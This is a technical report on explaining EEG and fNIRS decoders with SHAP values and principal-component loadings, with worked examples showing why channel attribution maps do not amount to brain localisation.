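# Attributing a Neural Decoder's Predictions to Recording Channels with SHAP and PCA Correlations, and Why the Maps Are Not Brain Localisation

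## Channels, decoders and what an attribution map is asked to show

Researchers who train a neural network to predict something from sensors on the head often map how much each sensor contributed to the prediction, then name the brain region under the sensors with the highest values. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EEG-PRIME* for a network that classifies covert speech, which is speech imagined but not said aloud. The electrodes T7, FT7 and TP7, on the left side of the head, stood out on their map. They wrote that these correspond to Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are involved in producing and understanding speech.

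The map comes from calculations on a trained network, while the remark about Broca's area concerns tissue inside the skull. Getting from the map to the remark takes several steps, and two common tools supply only some of them. One is SHAP values, which divide a prediction among a network's inputs or internal units. The other is correlations with principal components, which are weighted sums of sensors.

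### What the sensors record

In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes sit at standard positions on the scalp, and an amplifier measures the voltage difference between each one and a reference electrode. The review *Simultaneous functional near-infrared spectroscopy and electroencephalography for monitoring of human brain activity* gives the usual number of sensors as 16 to 256, the signal size as microvolts and the time resolution as about a millisecond. An electrode's name gives its position. Odd numbers are on the left and even numbers on the right, and most of the letters refer to a lobe of the brain: T means temporal, F frontal, O occipital and P parietal. A label such as T7 identifies only a position on the scalp, but the lobe letters make it easy to mistake for a brain region.

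A single neuron's electrical field is far too weak for a scalp electrode to detect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, trace the EEG signal to tens of thousands of pyramidal neurons in the cortex. These cells lie parallel to one another and at right angles to the cortical surface, so their small fields add up when they are active together. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* describes scalp electrodes as large and remote, and able to detect only such sums. Neurons that fire out of step or point in different directions contribute little to the signal, so a quiet electrode is weak evidence that the tissue below it is idle.

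Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure brain activity indirectly. When neurons in part of the cortex become active, more blood flows there, and the concentrations of oxygenated and deoxygenated hemoglobin change. A source on the scalp shines near-infrared light into the head, and a nearby detector measures how much comes back. The two forms of hemoglobin absorb different wavelengths to different degrees, so software can calculate how the concentration of each has changed. The blood response is slow, peaking about six seconds after the event that triggers it (Stute, Gossé and colleagues, 2025, *The fNIRS glossary project*).

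A channel is one recorded signal. In EEG it is usually the voltage of one electrode against the reference, though some clinical recordings use the difference between two neighbouring electrodes, which ties the channel to two locations. In fNIRS a channel is a source-detector pair. Stute and colleagues note that pictures often show it as a point midway between the two, at a depth of about half their distance. This point is a drawing convention, since the measurement is sensitive to a whole volume of tissue and the light also crosses skin and skull on its way in and out. Channels with a long distance between source and detector reflect changes in both the cortex and the body's general physiology, such as blood pressure. Channels with a short distance mostly reflect blood flow in the skin.

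The glossary uses "optode" for a single light source or detector, but some papers use it for a whole channel. *Hybrid Deep Learning Model to Estimate Cognitive Effort from fNIRS Signals* (Sharmin and Barmaki, 2025), for example, uses it for each of the sixteen channels of a headband worn on the forehead.

### What a decoder does with the recording

A decoder is a model that predicts a task, state or diagnosis from recorded signals. Its input is a table of numbers with one row per channel and one column per time point. Its output is usually a probability for each possible answer, such as left or right hand, one sleep stage or another, or patient or healthy control. *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists uses including sleep monitoring, seizure detection, fatigue detection, emotion recognition, device control and stroke rehabilitation.

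*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven decoders, ranging in size from EEGNet, with about 3,400 adjustable parameters, to REVE, with about 69 million. The larger ones are foundation models, which developers first train on large collections of unlabelled EEG and then adapt to a particular task.

The network has layers of units between its input and output. Each filter in a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position along the signal, so it detects one short pattern wherever it occurs. A recurrent layer processes the recording in time order and updates a set of stored numbers at every step, so earlier parts of the recording can affect how it processes later ones. The activation of a unit in these layers is a latent feature, a number that the network computes from the input and passes to later layers.

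Training adjusts a decoder's weights to improve its predictions, without anyone assigning a meaning to each latent feature. A single unit may end up mixing many channels, many moments and several kinds of signal, including noise, so a researcher cannot read each channel's contribution directly from the hidden layers. Attribution methods are used to estimate that contribution.

### From scores to a coloured head

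An attribution is a number representing how much one input or latent feature contributed to a model's output. An attribution map shows the attributions of all the channels, usually on a picture of the head. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a typical method. For each recording, an attribution method gives every channel a score in every block of time. Ma and Wang add up each channel's scores over time, average the totals over many recordings and plot the averages at the standard electrode positions, with colour filling the space between them. They then sort the electrodes into five groups (frontal, central, temporal, parietal and occipital), which they call anatomical brain regions, and add up the scores within each group.

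The calculation so far uses no measurement of anyone's brain anatomy. The colour between electrodes is interpolated, since no sensor recorded there, and the five "regions" are groups of neighbouring electrodes on the scalp. Each group's score is a sum rather than an average, so a group can score higher simply because it has more electrodes.

Similar colours can also mean different things. Ma and Wang keep the sign of each score, so a channel that pushes the prediction up in one second and down in the next may have a total near zero. Zhang and colleagues average the absolute size of the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the electrode's signal changed very slightly, so their map shows sensitivity in either direction. Zhang and colleagues include only test samples that the network classified correctly, and Ma and Wang include only correct classifications to which the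 model gave a probability of at least 0.7. Such maps therefore leave out whatever drives the decoder's mistakes.

Papers differ a good deal in what they conclude from attribution maps. *HyBRA-EEG* (2026) places the attribution in central scalp regions and calls the result consistent with known patterns in motor imagery (imagining a movement). Širca and colleagues use their maps to test plausibility, and count a map that favours the expected areas as "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of trustworthy decoding. *Spontaneous Spatial Cognition Emerges during Egocentric Video Viewing through Non-invasive BCI* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, interpreting gradients at the electrodes as a sign of spatially distinct "neural substrates". These papers use broadly the same type of calculation and differ mostly in how they word their conclusions.

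The plausibility test is useful because, as Zhou and colleagues warn, a motor imagery decoder may rely on noise from involuntary muscle movements, and a good accuracy score would not reveal this. A map that peaks far from the electrodes around the motor cortex would be a reason to check the decoder. But if the map peaks where expected, the name of the region still comes from earlier research, and the map is only consistent with it.

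### Three questions for one map

Readers, and sometimes authors, take a single map as the answer to three separate questions.

The question of what a model's output depends on is about one trained network and the data it receives. An experimenter can investigate it by changing the inputs and watching the output, without knowing anything about the brain. The answer may change if someone retrains the network or picks another design, even though the recordings are the same.

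*Which channels carry information about the target?* The answer depends on the recordings and the target, whether or not anyone has trained a decoder. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes the question precise by defining an important feature as one that has a statistical dependency with the target. A decoder can ignore an informative channel, for instance because a neighbouring channel already supplies the same information.

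*Which brain tissue produces that information?* Answering this question requires physiology and physics. A signal may not originate in the tissue under the sensor that picks it up best, because signals spread through the head. It may not even come from the brain. Zhou and colleagues mention models of sleep that picked out channels at the edge of the electrode cap. Those channels were informative about sleep, but their signal came from eye movements.

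An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a decoder uses two electrodes, A and B, to tell whether a person is doing a task or resting. A brain signal adds 3 microvolts at A during the task and nothing during rest. Jaw tension adds the same noise to both electrodes, and the amount varies from trial to trial regardless of the task. On a task trial with 5 microvolts of noise, A reads 8 and B reads 5. On a rest trial with 8 microvolts of noise, both read 8. Electrode A reads the same on both trials, so it cannot separate them alone. A decoder that subtracts B from A gets 3 on every task trial and 0 on every rest trial, so it is always right.

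This decoder's output depends equally on A and B, so an accurate map of the model should colour both. But only A is statistically related to the task, since the readings at B have the same average and spread whether the person is working or resting. B is a suppressor variable, an input that improves the prediction despite having no statistical association with the target. Here it does so by cancelling noise. The brain signal could come from a patch of cortex some centimetres away whose electrical field points towards A. In that case, neither of the regions under the coloured electrodes would be the source.

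The decoder and the map are both working correctly here. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature case of this type. The same caution applies to linear filters, which have no hidden layers. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* points out that an electrode's weight may reflect either its importance for the task or noise that the filter has to remove.

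B does become informative once the reading at A is known, so it would be a mistake to leave it out of a decoder. But it doesn't help much in finding where the brain performs the task, because the signal at B is only jaw tension.

### The chain from prediction to region

Many studies compute attributions for the channels directly, as Zhang and colleagues do, and then have one inference left to make, from channel to region. Sharmin and Barmaki take a longer route. They recorded fNIRS from people playing a quiz game, trained a network to predict quiz performance, and asked whether interpretability techniques could determine the brain region "most responsible for predicting cognitive effort". Their network receives principal components in place of the original channels, so its inputs have no position on the head. Working back from the prediction to a place takes four links:

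1. **Prediction to latent feature.** SHAP values rank the units of the network's recurrent layer by their contribution to the prediction.
2. **Latent feature to component.** A correlation, computed over many samples, pairs a unit with a principal component that rises and falls along with it (or opposite to it).
3. **Component to channel.** The loadings, which are the weights of the channels in that component, show which channels count most in it.
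4. **Channel to region.** The position of those channels on the forehead supplies the name of a part of the prefrontal cortex, the front portion of the brain.

Each link rests on a different relation. A unit contributes to a prediction, the unit varies together with a component, the component is a weighted sum of channels, and the channels lie over a region. All four statements can be true while the conclusion drawn from them is false. For example, a latent feature may correlate well with a component, but the part of the feature that separates right answers from wrong ones may be the part that the component does not share.

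Quiz performance, the target, affects the chain only through the network's training. SHAP values describe the network's output, whether right or wrong. The correlations and loadings describe how signals vary together, and the last link depends on where the headband sits. None of the four links tests whether a given channel is related to quiz performance.

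## How SHAP values are computed for a neural decoder

SHAP values divide a single prediction among a model's inputs. Suppose a decoder gives a recording a 0.9 probability of high workload, and its average output over a reference set of recordings is 0.4. The inputs' SHAP values then add up to the difference, 0.5. Inputs with positive values raised the output, and those with negative values lowered it.

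A decoder's inputs work in combination, so there is no obvious way to divide a prediction among them. A trained network also cannot run with part of its input missing, so finding out what it would predict without a channel means replacing that channel's values with something else.

### From a game to a prediction

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what the players in a game earn together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. How much an employee adds to the profit depends on who else is there, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of that contribution over all the groups of colleagues the employee might join.

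In symbols, let d be the number of players and v(S) what a group S earns on its own. The share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S and i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and s is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is a weight with a simple meaning: if the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution on arrival.

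Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total earnings; players who always add the same amount receive the same share; a player who never adds anything receives nothing; and when one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which earns 1 if all the members of a particular group turn up and nothing otherwise. The first three conditions require that 1 to be split equally among the group's members, and the fourth then fixes the shares in every other game.

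In 2001, Lipovetsky and Conklin used Shapley values to divide credit among correlated predictors in a regression, which meant fitting a separate model for every subset of predictors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later used a single model, replaced the withheld features with values from the training data, and sampled subsets instead of evaluating every one.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped these and other methods under the name SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They showed that six existing methods all describe a prediction as a base value plus one term for each feature that is present. They also proved that, among methods of this form, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. *Local accuracy* means that the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output. *Missingness* means that an absent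 feature receives an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

The theorem does not determine what v should be for a neural network, and Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement over Shapley-based attributions to the choice of v.

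### Standing in for an absent feature

To compute v(S) for a network, a program keeps the trial's values for the features in S, replaces all the others, and runs the network on the result. The simplest replacement is a fixed set of values, called a baseline.

For example, the model f = 2a + b + ab outputs 4 on a trial in which both inputs are 1. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, it outputs 0 with neither input, 2 with only a, and 1 with only b. Adding a first raises the output by 2, and adding it after b raises the output from 1 to 4, an increase of 3, so the average contribution of a is 2.5. Adding b first raises the output by 1, and adding it after a raises the output by 2, so the average contribution of b is 1.5. Each average equals the input's own term plus half of the product ab.

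If the baseline is instead a = 1, b = 0, the model's output there is 2. Input a has the same value in the trial as in the baseline, so keeping it changes nothing and its attribution is 0. Input b receives the whole rise from 2 to 4, which is 2. Input a had the larger attribution under the first baseline, even though the model and the trial are the same. Both sets of attributions are correct, since the first compares the trial with (0, 0) and the second compares it with (1, 0).

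A baseline of zero can be misleading, even though it looks neutral. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses a person's sex. With a zero baseline, a man's sex receives an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes male as 1. Zero isn't neutral for EEG either, because a run of zeros in a channel is a flat line, which is what a dead electrode would produce.

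The usual remedy is to use a set of real samples, called a background set. The program computes the attributions with each sample as the baseline, then averages them. With (0, 0) and (1, 0) as the background set, a gets 1.25 and b gets 1.75, so b now ranks first. The two attributions add up to 3, which is the output of 4 minus the average background output of 1.

SHAP values depend on the background distribution, the set of samples a prediction is compared with. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, give the example of a network that predicted a high mortality risk for a 67-year-old man. His age and sex accounted for most of that risk when he was compared with the general population, but neither mattered when he was compared with other men over 60. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls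 the background distribution "important, but often overlooked" for this reason. Similarly, a decoder's map shows what distinguishes a trial from rest if the background is resting recordings from the same person. If the background includes recordings from everyone in the study, the map also reflects what distinguishes that person from the others, such as a thicker skull or a looser cap.

*Marginal* replacement draws the stand-in values without regard to the features that were kept. *Conditional* replacement draws only values that are consistent with the kept features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement, then assumed that the features are independent to make the calculation practical, which turns it into marginal replacement. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but neighbouring electrodes and neighbouring time points are not.

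To see the difference in the small model, suppose a and b are neighbouring electrodes that always read the same, either both 0 or both 1, equally often. When both read 1, marginal replacement assigns 1.25 to a and 0.75 to b, but it runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Under conditional replacement, if a is 1 then b must be 1 too, and vice versa, so either input alone gives the full output of 4. The average output is 2, so the two inputs split the remaining 2 equally and each gets 1.

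The conditional version therefore shares credit between inputs that carry the same information, even if the model ignores one of them. If the model is instead f = 4a, which does not use b, conditional replacement still gives 1 to each input, while marginal replacement gives 2 to a and nothing to b. Chen and colleagues mention a mortality model that had no access to body mass index, yet conditional values rated body mass index as important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. They recommend marginal values for learning how a model works and conditional values for learning what information it depends on. Conditional values are also much harder to estimate, because they require modelling how every subset of features depends on the rest.

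A decoder's SHAP map usually shows marginal SHAP values, so it describes the network rather than the recordings. Both marginal and conditional SHAP values can give credit to a channel that carries no information about the target, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* proves for a two-feature classifier.

Nearly all decoder studies use the network's output as v, but other quantities are possible. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative called SAGE, in which v is the model's average error with its sign reversed. Its Shapley values measure how much each feature helps reduce this error across a dataset, so they depend on the true labels, which ordinary SHAP values do not use.

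### Estimating the values for a network

The exact formula requires v for every possible group of features, and d features form 2^d groups. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. An EEG decoder that takes 61 channels and 500 time points has 30,500 features, and the number of groups has more than 9,000 digits. Every SHAP map of such a decoder is therefore an estimate, which the common software can compute in several ways.

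*KernelSHAP* treats the model as a black box. It picks groups of features at random, runs the model on each group with background values in the gaps, and then fits a linear equation to the results, with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each feature absent. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee worked out how much each group must count in the fit for this to give Shapley values. A group of s features out of d gets the weight

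(d − 1) / ( C(d, s) × s × (d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of groups of that size. Very small and very large groups count most, because they show most clearly what a single feature does. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, so the fit has to match those two exactly.

For the two-input model with a zero baseline, the fitted values for a and b must sum to 4 while staying as close as possible to 2 for a alone and 1 for b alone. The closest fit is 2.5 and 1.5, which misses each target by 0.5 and matches the direct calculation.

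KernelSHAP uses only the network's outputs, but it needs many of them. With 2,000 groups and 100 background samples, explaining one trial takes 200,000 runs of the network. For 30,500 inputs, 2,000 groups are still far too few, because 2,000 equations cannot determine 30,500 coefficients without a further assumption, such as that most of them are zero. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for small images of handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels. Repeating the calculation also gives somewhat different answers. The method suits a few dozen inputs, so it is a reasonable choice when each whole channel counts as one feature.

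*DeepSHAP* saves time by using the network's internal structure. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's run on the trial with its run on a reference. The program records every unit's activation in both runs, then works backwards from the output. At each non-linear unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input and treats this ratio as a weight. For each input, it multiplies the weights and ratios along every path to the output, adds up these products, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the input's values in the two runs. Zhou and colleagues report that the designers of EEGNet used DeepLIFT to check that their network relied on channels near task-related brain regions.

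DeepSHAP's values always add up to the change in the output, but they divide it among the inputs only approximately. For example, a ReLU, the most common kind of unit in deep networks, might compute a − b and output zero if the result is negative. If a = 2 and b = 1, with a reference of zero for both, the unit's input and output both go from 0 to 1. The ratio is therefore 1, and DeepSHAP assigns 2 to a and −1 to b. The exact values are 1.5 and −0.5. DeepSHAP's values differ from these because its ratio does not account for the fact that b has no effect when it is added first, since the output is already zero and cannot fall further.

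The 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues tested a similar case, a ReLU applied to the sum of four inputs plus 100, with 100 random samples. The standard rule was clearly less accurate than a variant that handles the inputs pushing up and the inputs pushing down separately. (That variant gets the subtraction example exactly right.)

The same paper corrected a flaw in the original DeepSHAP, which used the average of all the inputs as its only reference. It proved that averaging the attributions over many references leads to SHAP values. For a non-linear model, using the average input as the reference gives a different answer. In an image classifier, a single all-black reference gave dark parts of a picture little credit whatever they showed, and using 1,000 random references removed this bias. EEG is prone to the same problem because brain waves in different trials are mostly out of step and cancel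 when averaged, leaving an average trial close to a flat line.

DeepSHAP takes about one backward pass through the network for each background sample, so 100 samples take about 100 passes, each covering all 30,500 inputs. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues lists the method as biased but free of random variation, so it gives the same values every time for a fixed background, but those values may be inaccurate. Lundberg and Lee derived DeepSHAP from components with simple exact solutions: linear layers, max pooling and units with a single input. That list does not include the gates in many recurrent layers, which multiply two changing quantities. DeepSHAP can still do well in practice on recurrent networks. In a simulation with 60 inputs, the 2019 paper applied it to a recurrent network that fed a tree model, and its ranking of the inputs performed slightly better than KernelSHAP's. The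 paper attributes this partly to sampling noise in KernelSHAP.

*GradientExplainer* uses expected gradients, which Sarpong and Commey discuss under the name GradientSHAP. The program picks a background sample at random and then a random point on the straight line between that sample and the trial. At that point it computes the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes with each input, and multiplies it by the difference between the trial and the background sample. It repeats this many times and averages:

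φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x is the trial, x′ a random background sample and α a random number between 0 and 1.

For the small model and a zero baseline, the gradient for a is 2 + b. It rises from 2 to 3 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its average is 2.5. The average for b is 1.5. Both averages match the Shapley values for this model, but the two methods can disagree for others. For f = a × b², also at a = b = 1, expected gradients give one third to a and two thirds to b, while the Shapley values are one half each. The gradient method raises all the inputs together in small steps, whereas Shapley's formula switches each one fully on or off. The gradient method therefore gives a related quantity, the Aumann-Shapley value, which Chen and colleagues (2019) argue is fundamentally different from the SHAP values that people want to estimate.

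The method requires a network with usable gradients, which nearly all neural decoders have. The values are noisy with few draws, but one backward pass gives the gradient for every input, so a few hundred draws are practical even for long recordings.

All of these methods can also attribute predictions to units inside a network. The activations of a recurrent layer then replace the channels and time points as inputs, and f is the part of the network above that layer. Sharmin and Barmaki, for example, rank recurrent units this way. The stand-in values become activations from background samples, and mixing activations from two trials may give a combination that the lower layers could never produce.

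### Splicing two recordings together

For a time series, marginal replacement means replacing pieces of one recording with pieces of another.

If the trial is at +10 microvolts at a splice and the background sample is at −8, the mixture jumps by 18 microvolts from one time point to the next. When every time point is a separate feature, a random group of features can produce hundreds of such jumps in one channel. Many studies filter out fast fluctuations before they train a decoder. In the workload study discussed below, the recordings contained little above 40 cycles per second and had 250 time points per second, so replacing every other point with a background value would create fluctuations of up to 125 cycles per second. The network was never trained on signals like these, so its training did not determine how it should respond to them, but its outputs for such mixtures still enter the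 definition of the attributions.

GradientExplainer avoids the jumps because it blends the two recordings instead of splicing them. But an equal blend of two unrelated, equally strong signals has only half the power of either. This affects the many decoders that rely on the power of certain brain rhythms, because some of the blends they are run on are weaker than both the background and the trial. DeepSHAP runs the network only on intact recordings, but the values it is meant to approximate are still defined by the spliced ones.

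Larger features reduce the problem. Cutting each channel into ten blocks of 50 time points leaves at most nine seams per channel. Replacing a whole channel leaves none, but it creates a mismatch between channels because electrodes share much of their signal. For example, an eye blink may appear at every forehead electrode except the replaced one.

Sarpong and Commey count these unrealistic mixtures among the main failings of Shapley-based scores, together with sensitivity to the baseline. They also cite experiments in which deliberate tampering produced almost any desired attribution map while barely changing the prediction. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies to report theirs. This seems a minimum requirement, because a reader who does not know the background set cannot tell what a map compares the trial with, even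 if the rest of the study is careful.

### From time points to one number per channel

For a decoder with 61 channels and 500 time points, SHAP produces 500 values per channel for every trial and class. A map of the head shows only one value per channel, so these values must be combined, and the rule for combining them can change which channel ranks highest.

The same SHAP values can rank channels differently depending on how they are combined across time. If one channel has values of +3 and −3 at two time points and another has +1 and +1, adding the values gives 0 for the first channel and 2 for the second, while averaging their absolute values gives 3 and 1.

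The signed sum measures how far a channel moved the prediction overall, and the sums for all channels add up to the model's output minus its average output on the background data. Ma and Wang use this rule, so opposite contributions can cancel in their maps. The absolute average measures how much a channel's individual time points mattered, regardless of direction, but these averages don't add up to the same difference. Errors in the estimates also can't cancel, so a channel whose true values are all zero still gets a positive average if its estimates scatter around zero.

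A program can also treat each whole channel as one player from the start, replacing all its time points together. The result can differ from the signed sum of the channel's time-point values. Suppose a model multiplies three numbers, two from channel X and one from channel Y, with every number equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. As separate players, the three numbers get one third each, so X has a total of two thirds. As whole channels, X and Y get one half each, because the product is zero unless both are present. Whole channels are the more natural players for a question about channels. They also cut the number of features from 30,500 to 61, and a 16-channel fNIRS headband has only 65,536 possible groups of channels, few enough for an exact calculation.

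Averaging over trials raises the same issue. If a channel's total is +2 in one trial and −2 in the next, taking the absolute value before averaging gives 2, while taking it afterward gives 0.

*Patient-independent Epileptic Seizure Prediction using Deep Learning Models* (Dissanayake, Fernando and colleagues, 2020) was an early use of SHAP values at the level of EEG channels. Its network predicted whether a seizure would follow within an hour from ten seconds of EEG, converted to a 13-by-201 table of frequency measures for each of 23 channels. Dissanayake and colleagues summed the absolute values of each channel's 2,613 attributions, which ranks the channels in the same order as averaging those absolute values would. The paper does not specify the explainer or the background set.

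They reported that almost all channels contributed to the predictions. This is almost guaranteed when absolute values are summed, because a channel scores zero only if all 2,613 of its values are exactly zero. In two patients, the leading channels changed at about the time the prediction switched from "normal" to "seizure coming". This shift is not independent evidence that something changed in the brain, because SHAP values must add up to the output minus the background average, so some of them must change when the output jumps. For patients with only 22 recorded channels, they filled the 23rd row with the average of the others, so one of those patients' "channels" had no location on the head.

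*SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework* (Chaturvedi and Ahirwal, 2026) describes its method more explicitly. Fifteen people worked on a set of simultaneous tasks at three levels of difficulty, in three sessions a week apart. EEGNet classified two-second pieces of the recordings as low, medium or high workload, with an accuracy of up to about 83 percent. To explain its classifications, Chaturvedi and Ahirwal used GradientExplainer on 50 test samples, with an unspecified amount of the training data as background. They describe one chart as showing the average magnitude of each channel's SHAP values, but the main ranking lists "mean SHAP values" without mentioning magnitude.

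The paper identifies T8, PO3, PO8, O2, CP3 and Pz as influential and describes the important channels as consistent across people and sessions. A further analysis used ten samples per workload level from each person and session. Its top ten channels, led by O1 and P6, include only two of those six, PO8 and O2. Most channels in both lists lie towards the back of the head, so the lists agree more on the broad pattern than on individual electrodes.

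The numbers in that top ten also fit poorly with the claim of consistency. O1 has a mean of 0.000135 and a standard deviation of 0.000087. Across the ten channels, the standard deviation ranges from about half the mean to more than the mean, in the case of P7. The channel in tenth place has a mean of 0.000098, so the gap between first and tenth is smaller than the typical variation of either. A ranking like this may describe the group average reasonably well and still be wrong for many of the people in it. (The values are tiny because there are so many inputs. A probability of 1 shared equally among 30,500 of them comes to about 0.00003 each.)

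The SHAP values reported with a neural decoder sometimes come from a different model. *A multi-dimensional CNN-Bi-GRU* (Paneru, 2026) presents a deep network that classifies seizure types with 96 percent accuracy, and its abstract reports that channel 5 contributes most to the predictions. But the SHAP values come from an ensemble of decision trees, which the methods section identifies as Extra Trees and the results section as XGBoost, which was 92 percent accurate. The trees received each second of EEG as 9,500 numbers, 500 for each of 19 channels, and the study then combined the SHAP values into one per channel. Channel 5 may well matter to the deep network too, but the SHAP values from the trees cannot establish that.

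## Principal components of the channels and what their loadings mean

SHAP assigns a value to each of a network's inputs. Sharmin and Barmaki's network takes twelve principal components as input instead of sixteen fNIRS channels, so any statement about the channels also depends on how each component combines them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) turns correlated channels into uncorrelated weighted sums of channels and orders these sums by how much they vary. The calculation uses only the recordings, not the task, the correct answers or the decoder.

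### From correlated channels to components

Researchers commonly begin by standardising each channel, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then compute the correlation between every pair of channels. For n channels, this gives an n-by-n matrix R with 1s on the diagonal. R is also the covariance matrix of the standardised channels.

The first component is the weighted sum of channels with the largest possible variance. Doubling all the weights would raise the variance without changing the pattern, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show, the best set of weights a then satisfies

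R a = λ a

Multiplying the weights a by the table R only scales them by a factor λ. Such a set of weights is an eigenvector of R, and its eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the weighted sum. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the first component. The one with the next largest gives the second, which has the most variance of any weighted sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are n components.

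A principal component is a weighted sum of the standardised channel values z₁, …, zₙ, and the weights a₁, …, aₙ are its loadings. The value of this sum on one trial or at one moment is the component's score, t = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ. Each standardised channel has a variance of 1, so the total variance is n, and a component whose scores have variance λ explains the fraction λ/n of it.

In this report, "loading" means a channel's weight in a unit-length component, but some papers use the word for a rescaled weight. *On the analysis of clonogenic survival data*, a study of how cells resist radiation, multiplies each weight by √λ, where λ is the component's eigenvalue, to get the correlation between the component and the original variable. Both versions rank channels identically within a component, but the same weight can correspond to very different correlations in different components. A weight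 of 0.25 means a correlation of 0.75 in a component with an eigenvalue of 9, but only 0.125 in one with an eigenvalue of 0.25. For channels that haven't been standardised, *Statistical hypothesis testing of factor loading in principal component analysis* derives the correlation as √λ times the weight, divided by the channel's standard deviation.

Many PCA programs subtract each channel's average but do not standardise the channels unless the user asks. Without standardising, the channels with the largest signals dominate the first components, and in EEG these are often forehead electrodes that pick up eye blinks. Standardising gives a badly attached electrode that records mostly noise as much weight as a good one. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that the two sets of components have no direct relation to each other, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

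*Assessing the effectiveness of spatial PCA on SVM-based decoding of EEG data* describes PCA as widely used to reduce the number of inputs before classification. It is common in decoding because neighbouring channels share so much of their signal. A decoder with fewer inputs has fewer weights to fit, which matters when trials are scarce. Sharmin and Barmaki, who had 256 quiz responses, went from sixteen inputs to twelve, citing efficiency. *Survey on the research direction of EEG-based signal processing* adds that PCA can isolate eye and muscle interference, which software can then remove before reconstructing the signal.

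### Two channels, only one with a task signal

Two channels have only one correlation, r, so their components can be worked out by hand. Multiplying the correlation matrix by (1, 1) gives (1 + r, 1 + r), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1 − r, −(1 − r)). Both vectors are therefore eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r. Scaled to unit length, they are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so every loading is about 0.71 or −0.71. The components are the sum and the difference of the two channels, whatever those channels measure, and r affects only how much variance each component has and which one comes first.

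Suppose, as in the earlier example of jaw tension, that electrode A records a brain signal plus muscle noise and electrode B records the same noise alone. The brain signal is +1 during the task and −1 during rest, which occur equally often, and the noise varies independently of the task with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between the two recordings is then 0.89. The sum component explains about 95 percent of the variance and the difference component about 5 percent.

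Electrode B has no statistical association with the task, yet its loadings are as large as A's in both components. If the brain signal moved from A to B, the correlation, both eigenvalues and the size of all four loadings would not change. The loadings therefore cannot show which electrode has the task signal.

A component's variance is also a poor guide to its relevance to the task. The sum component correlates with the task at only 0.23, while the difference component, which has much less variance, correlates with it at 0.97 because subtraction removes most of the noise. Jolliffe and Cadima mention a common, if subjective, practice of keeping enough components to explain 70 percent of the variance. Here that rule would keep the sum and discard the difference, leaving a decoder with very little information about the task.

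*Dimensionality Reduction and Channel Selection of Motor Imagery Electroencephalographic Data* (Naeem, Brunner and Pfurtscheller, 2009) reports a similar result in real recordings, using 22 EEG channels from eight people who imagined moving the left hand, right hand, foot or tongue. Naeem and colleagues reduced the channels to between 6 and 21 principal components, then ran independent component analysis, which looks for mixtures that are statistically independent as well as uncorrelated, and trained a classifier on the result. Six principal components kept 98 to 99 percent of the variance, but accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of components decreased, and they concluded that at least 20 of the 22 components were necessary.

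They also ran the independent component analysis on all 22 channels and picked six components by eye, looking for known patterns of motor imagery. Accuracy was 61.9 percent, close to the 63.9 percent with all 22 and about 14 points above the result with six principal components. Choosing by eye from the same recordings may have inflated the accuracy slightly. The recordings still contained artifacts, so blinks and slow drifts probably made up much of the variance that PCA preserved.

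Variance did work as a criterion in one test. The independent components were filtered to 8–30 cycles per second, the range in which imagined movement is known to change brain rhythms, and the eight with the most variance were kept. Accuracy was 63.1 percent, but the useful information came from knowing which frequencies to look at.

### Arbitrary signs and near-ties

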